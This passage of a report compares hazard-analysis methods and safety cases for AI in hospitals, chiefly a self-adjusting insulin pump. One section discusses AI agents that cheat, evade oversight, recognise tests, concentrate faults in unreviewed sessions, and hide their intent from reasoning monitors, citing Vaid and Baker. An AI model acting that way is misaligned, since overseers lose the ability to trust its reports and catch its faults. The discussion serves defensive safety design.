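The FRAM analysis identified safeguards that lose their calibration through ordinary use. Exceptions accumulate, the agent produces more code for the same number of reviewers, and staff remove warnings that have never caught anything. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures cause all of them, so the safeguards weaken together. Reviewers also gradually come to see the agent's code as part of what is normal. Replacing the model can disrupt calibration faster, because the monitoring may still suit the old model.

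The experiments give these findings some independent support. In the teams that built the sepsis program, no agent was effectively responsible for safety. The booking agents often received messages too late, and replacing the model could greatly change the safety gap. However, these teams contained no people, so the experiments do not show how common the problems are in companies.

Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents and had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. The lack of operational data matters most for FRAM, which is meant to describe how work is actually done. They also acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. They generated some of the scenarios with language models and then reviewed the output. They did not rank the hazards because they had no basis for estimating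 how likely or severe each one was.

The researchers considered fault trees, bow-ties, HAZOP and FMEA but did not use them, mainly because they thought these methods were unsuited to hazards that arise from interactions. The study therefore cannot show that the older methods would have missed these hazards. A fault tree could easily include "the order to stop arrives too late", but analysts would have to think of it first.

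### When an agent may not act in good faith

None of the hazards found with FRAM requires an agent to work against its supervisors. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues state that an agent would violate this assumption if it deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid oversight. They also had to override FRAM's default assumption that technology varies little, and they suggest extending the method to cover functions that are neither human nor conventional technology.

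An agent can break a rule without acting in bad faith in this sense. The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason, much as a nurse might skip a check because everyone else does. FRAM can represent that kind of adjustment, but it has no good way to represent an agent that looks for the moment when several safeguards happen to be weak.

Linear methods have a similar problem with probabilities. A review that covers 95% of an agent's sessions will miss at least 5% of accidental faults if they are spread evenly, but deliberate faults may be concentrated in the sessions that are not reviewed. A fault tree that multiplies the miss rates of several checks could therefore greatly underestimate the risk. Tests of a single agent are also less informative if the agent can recognise that it is being tested. Even if no agent misbehaves deliberately, the risk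 for a team is difficult to calculate. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a way to combine the effects of controls along a single path to failure, but states that the method does not yet cover teams of agents with overlapping controls.

STPA can at least include bad faith as a cause. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss scenario in which an AI system has different goals from its designers and obeys instructions only when they don't interfere with those goals. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues note that STPA already deals with people, who can also deceive, but that deception by AI may differ in speed and scale. Their analysis leaves out interactions between agents. Reid and colleagues cover teams but largely set deception aside because, in 2025, they saw unreliable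 agents as the more common problem.

Feedback is likely to be the weak point of an STPA of such an agent. When analysts find that a supervisor knows too little, they usually recommend more information, but this helps only if the agent cannot distort it. Vaid describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who added a monitor of agents' written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents continued to cheat but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Analysts should therefore mark which feedback comes from the agent and which from an independent source.

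They could also take STPA's worst-case approach further by assuming that the agent may take any action its permissions allow, and then asking which safety constraints would still hold. They would not need to know the agent's motives or estimate a probability. A constraint that makes the dangerous action impossible, as Leveson's incompatible tube connectors do, would still hold, but one that depends on the agent reporting its own mistakes would not.

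## How can an assurance case stay valid while the team changes?

A safety constraint protects patients only while its designers' assumptions hold. For example, incompatible connectors stop staff from connecting a feeding tube to a medication line until someone buys an adapter that joins the two. Hospitals and manufacturers can record these assumptions in a safety case, monitor them, and revise the case when one stops being true.

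### From findings to an argument

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Regulators, who had previously checked compliance with set rules, began setting goals and leaving operators to show how they would meet them.

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the pump reacts to a paused feed within ten minutes". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a test result or a ward's records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough, and the assumptions are the conditions that reasoning depends on.

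A hazard analysis is rarely enough evidence by itself. A completed FMEA shows that a team thought about failures, but not that the remedies work. Its main use in a safety case is to identify the claims the hospital needs to make and then test.

Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, set the insulin pump scenario in an English unit with 16 beds, about 100 nurses and 1,300 patients a year. The top claim for that unit could be that patients on the self-adjusting pump have severe low blood sugar no more often than patients on the current pumps. Each method could contribute a supporting claim. The figures here are illustrative.

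1. *Readings that nurses take at the bedside reach the pump.* In the FMEA, the highest-scoring failure was a nurse measuring blood sugar by hand but not entering the result, so the hospital connects the meters to the pumps. Its evidence is a test in which all 500 readings arrived. Even that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), so the pump must also warn the nurse when the connection is down.
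2. *Within ten minutes of the feed stopping, or of losing information about it, the pump stops using a rate or lower limit that presumes feeding.* This is the STPA constraint with a deadline. Engineers test it by pausing a feed on a bench, then by unplugging the cable between the pumps. If a patient is in danger 80 minutes after the feed stops, a ten-minute deadline leaves time for the insulin already in the body to lose its effect.
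3. *While a patient is away for a scan, someone who knows about the insulin checks blood sugar at least every 70 minutes.* A FRAM study of everyday work explains why checks slip during scans, and the times on patients' charts show how often they do. If the pump fails to react, a check within 70 minutes still comes before the patient is in danger.

The pump's success as a safeguard can weaken the nurse's check, even though the two safeguards look independent. If the pump reacts well for months, nurses may start to check later.

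These claims also do not establish the top claim, because a mislabelled syringe could still cause an overdose. A full case would need claims about the other hazards and a reason to believe that the analysts had found them. Habli and colleagues add a separate argument here about how the analysts looked for hazards and how far to trust their list. An honest version for a hospital would mention how little the two English teams' FMEAs of the same drugs overlapped.

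### Monitoring the assumptions

Each assumption needs an indicator that someone can measure, a threshold and an action:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside readings reach the pump | Share of the meters' readings that also appear in the pumps' logs | Below 99% in any week | Nurses enter readings by hand until technicians repair the connection |
| The pump learns of feed changes in time | Time from the change in the feed pump's log to the insulin pump's update | Any update that takes over 5 minutes | Engineers look for the cause; after a second case, nurses set the rate by hand whenever a feed stops |
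| Staff check on time during scans | Time between blood sugar checks | More than 5% of intervals over 65 minutes in a month | A nurse accompanies every patient on insulin, and analysts observe the work again |
| Nurses can still set the rate themselves | Simulator test twice a year | Fewer than 95% choose a safe rate | Nurses run more infusions by hand |
| Nurses have time to supervise | Patients on automatic insulin per nurse | More than two on any shift | The unit puts fewer pumps in automatic mode |
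| The pump runs the software that engineers tested | Version number in the pump's log | Any other version | Nurses set the rate by hand until engineers repeat the tests |

The thresholds for feed changes and blood sugar checks are stricter than the limits in the claims, so the unit has some warning before a claim becomes false.

The average update time would be a poor indicator for feed changes. If 198 of a month's 200 updates take one minute and the other two take 90 minutes, the average is under two minutes, even though two patients were at risk for an hour and a half. The start time also has to come from the feed pump, because the insulin pump cannot record a change it never received.

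Counting cases of severe low blood sugar would be simpler but slower to reveal a problem. If 300 patients a year use the pump and 2% have an episode, the unit sees about six episodes a year. If the rate doubled, the unit would still have a 1 in 5 chance of seeing at most one in the next three months. Feed interruptions are much more common. At the rate found in the review of 100 intensive care patients, these 300 patients would have about 1,700 a year, or 33 a week, so a slow connection would become obvious within days.

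Adding indicators can make monitoring less useful because each one adds false alarms. If each of six indicators has a 2% chance of crossing its threshold by chance in any week, the unit will have about six false alarms a year. With 60 indicators it would have more than one a week, and staff would probably start treating them like any other nuisance alert.

Some monitoring can happen inside the system. Habli and colleagues describe aviation designs that switch to a simpler alternative when an AI component performs below a threshold. Detecting poor performance is difficult for an image classifier, because the right answer is usually unknown at the time. It is easier for an insulin pump, because later blood sugar readings indicate whether its decisions are working. However, the pump needs a reading from another source to detect a faulty sensor.

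Listing the assumptions under each claim also helps the hospital decide what to recheck after a change. If the manufacturer updates the pump's algorithm, engineers have to repeat the bench tests of its reaction to a paused feed. They need to repeat the meter test only if the update affects that connection. They should also observe the nurses' checks during scans, because nurses may check less carefully if the new version works better. A staffing change affects the claim about scans even if the software stays the same.

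### What the rules require

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under it, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and continue to collect information once the device is in use. In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. The guidance covers retraining, autonomy and gradual decline in a model's performance, according to BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, the British edition. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it would suit the insulin pump but not an assistant that uses a language model to draft clinical notes.

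In England, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. Manufacturers document their compliance in a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, as NHS England's *Clinical Safety* page explains. The current versions date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all 11 of its focus groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory. It also reports important gaps, including AI governance and complex interactions between systems, and that participants wanted stronger monitoring after deployment. The consultation on a revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page. Health bodies must "have regard to" the existing standards, but recent changes in the law allow future versions to be binding, including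 on IT suppliers.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with a device. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and how they could affect benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for AI in such products until 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can keep selling a model that was already on the market by then, as long as its design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new pump in 2029 that has never had to meet the rules, and the manufacturer would have a reason to avoid major improvements.

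| Rules | Method of analysis | Interaction between staff and AI | Reassessment after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 and its guidance | Manufacturer's choice | Includes foreseeable misuse; the guidance adds autonomy | Manufacturer reviews information from use |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Organisation's choice | Partly, because DCB0160 covers use, but with gaps on AI | Required after modifications |
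| US change plans | Manufacturer's choice | Limited, because the plan is for the device | Changes outside the plan may need a new application |
| EU AI Act | Provider's choice | Overseers must be able to recognise automation bias and override the AI | Provider monitors the system; substantial modifications need a new assessment |

Leaving the method open fits the goal-based approach. A manufacturer can adopt a better method without waiting for a new standard, but can also rely on an FMEA in which nobody asked what assumptions about feeding were built into the pump.

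The EU rules give the most attention to human oversight. In the amended text published by the European Commission, *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since faulty advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Overseers must also be able to stop the system "in a safe state". For an insulin pump, the safe state isn't obvious, because stopping insulin altogether would harm some patients.

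*Article 9* requires risk management throughout the system's life, but only for risks that the provider can reduce through development, design or technical information, so it does not cover a shortage of nurses. *Article 72* requires monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and *Recital 155* adds other devices and software, which would include the feed pump. Neither mentions changes in how nurses work.

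According to *Recital 128*, a system needs a new assessment when its purpose changes or when a change may affect its compliance. Changes the system learns after deployment do not require one if the provider planned them and had them assessed in advance. The pump could therefore learn each patient's needs without a new assessment. Only the hospital is in a position to notice if nurses gradually check less often, and this would not trigger a new assessment either, because the product has not changed.

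The hospital may not even know when the product has changed. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to "make available" their safety case reports, but hospitals can struggle to find out about new releases and obtain the revised case, according to the consultancy Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025). Safehand recommends requiring manufacturers to send updates proactively. Until that happens, the hospital may first learn of a change from the version number in the pump's own log.

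The European rules could still change. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it can limit the AI Act's requirements because device law has equivalent ones. In December 2025, it also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

### Assuring the whole system

Habli and colleagues propose a safety case that covers more than the product. They call their argument "BIG" because it balances safety against other concerns such as privacy and fairness, integrates the technical and social sides, and is grounded in established safety practice.

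The top-level argument is an ethical one about who benefits and who bears the risks. An argument about the whole system, covering hazards, staff and the setting, supports it. Arguments about the AI models, including their training data and tests, come below that. For the insulin pump, the hospital's need for a safe response to a paused feed would become a requirement in the system argument, then a test of the algorithm in the model argument.

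The system argument has to cover what happens both inside and outside the conditions the designers planned for. For example, a hospital would have to explain what the pump does when it loses its network connection as a patient leaves the ward. Habli and colleagues describe the setting using the FRAM study of intensive care infusions. The study's findings about spoken orders would be part of the case, and a designer who required an electronic prescription for every infusion would have to address them.

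Habli and colleagues regard a safety case as something that changes with new evidence, but they focus on the structure of the case, so a hospital still has to decide which thresholds to set and when to reopen a claim.

Preston and colleagues want a human-centred framework that specifies what evidence would show that people, tools and organisations interact safely. They have not built it yet. They plan to derive initial requirements from their review of 22 projects and a literature survey, then develop the framework through activities such as focus groups. Sujan and Habli worked on both proposals, so the two do not independently support each other.

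The most basic objection is that a safety case may only add paperwork. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which the Nimrod accident illustrated. They also acknowledge the critics' point that no robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. A hospital can at least record what each case changed. If staff crossed several thresholds in a year and nobody acted, or if the analysis never led to a change in the design or the work, the record would support the critics' objection to that case.

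Even a useful finding may require a change the project team has no power to make. A ward manager can send a nurse with a patient to the scanner but cannot hire ten more nurses or rewrite the pump's algorithm. In *Systemic AI Safety*, Macrae (2026) asks who will decide when an indicator calls for action and who will ensure that improvements happen. NHS England also asks in its consultation whether the standards should cover organisations' accountability for risks that pass between systems.

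One partial answer is to include an action the unit can take alone. For example, if the manufacturer won't change the pump's lower limit, the unit can stop using automatic control when a feed is paused. Such restrictions make the pump less useful, which may give managers and the manufacturer a reason to fix the underlying problem.

### What the methods cost

Studies seldom report how long an analysis took, and those that do count the time differently:

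| Method | Reported effort | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees, FMEA and STPA | 88, 94 and 116 minutes on average | Groups of students analysing small systems |
| FMEA and STPA | About the same time for each | One analyst per method, a car that brakes by itself |
| STPA | About three days for two researchers | EPRI's blind test at a nuclear plant |
| STPA | 200 to 250 hours (estimate) | Adaptive radiotherapy with Synchrony |
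| FRAM | 320 person-hours to collect the data | Brain surgery, with a simulation |
| FRAM | Meetings about once a month for nine months | Intensive care infusions |

The two direct comparisons suggest that STPA takes about as long as FMEA or somewhat longer. The other figures mostly reflect the size of the system and the detail of the analysis. An interpretive FRAM study with a few workshops would take much less time than the brain surgery simulation.

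A detailed STPA and a FRAM study on the scale of the largest examples would together take a hospital 520 to 570 hours, if the STPA estimate also counts person-hours. That is about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting any FMEA, testing or monitoring. Few hospitals could spare that much staff time for every AI tool. The NHS focus groups widely supported different requirements for different levels of risk. The consultation also asks whether clinical safety officers, who approve IT systems as safe for use, need protected time for the work.

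Hospitals could also share some of the analysis work. A control diagram of the pump would be largely the same everywhere, so the manufacturer could supply it and each hospital could add its own staff and equipment. A FRAM study is harder to transfer because it describes local habits, but the same ward could reuse it when assessing its next tool.

### An order for combining them

The weaknesses of the methods suggest an order:

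1. Before choosing a product, analysts observe everyday work with the existing equipment and use FRAM to describe how it varies. They include porters and dietitians as well as doctors and nurses. This gives them contexts, such as a paused feed, that the other methods would need someone to supply.
2. They use STPA to examine the proposed team in those contexts. The control diagram includes the manufacturer and IT staff. If several controllers can take the same action, analysts also check for gaps and overlaps.
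3. They apply FMEA or fault trees to the equipment and tasks on which the safety constraints depend. Failure records are most useful here, for example to estimate how often a connection fails.
4. They test the precautions, write the safety case and monitor its assumptions. After a few months of use, they observe the work again, because staff will have adapted to the AI.

Starting with everyday work makes sense on a ward, where much of the uncertainty is about what people do. It may suit other systems less well. For nuclear plants, EPRI's engineers suggested starting with a fault tree and then using STPA.

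A hospital with little time could keep the same order but do less at each stage. It could spend a day observing scans and feeding, draw one control diagram with the people who do the work, and limit the FMEA to a few critical steps. This shorter analysis would miss some hazards, but probably fewer than a detailed FMEA whose process map omits feeding.

Researchers have tried combinations but not this full sequence. The SAM project used three methods on one intensive care unit. Preston and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle project that used STPA and FRAM together to develop resilience requirements. Neither project compared different orders or tested whether a combination finds more than one method does in the same number of hours. Hospitals about to introduce the same AI tool could test both questions by following different plans with equal time, then comparing how many of the first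 year's incidents each hospital had anticipated in its analysis.
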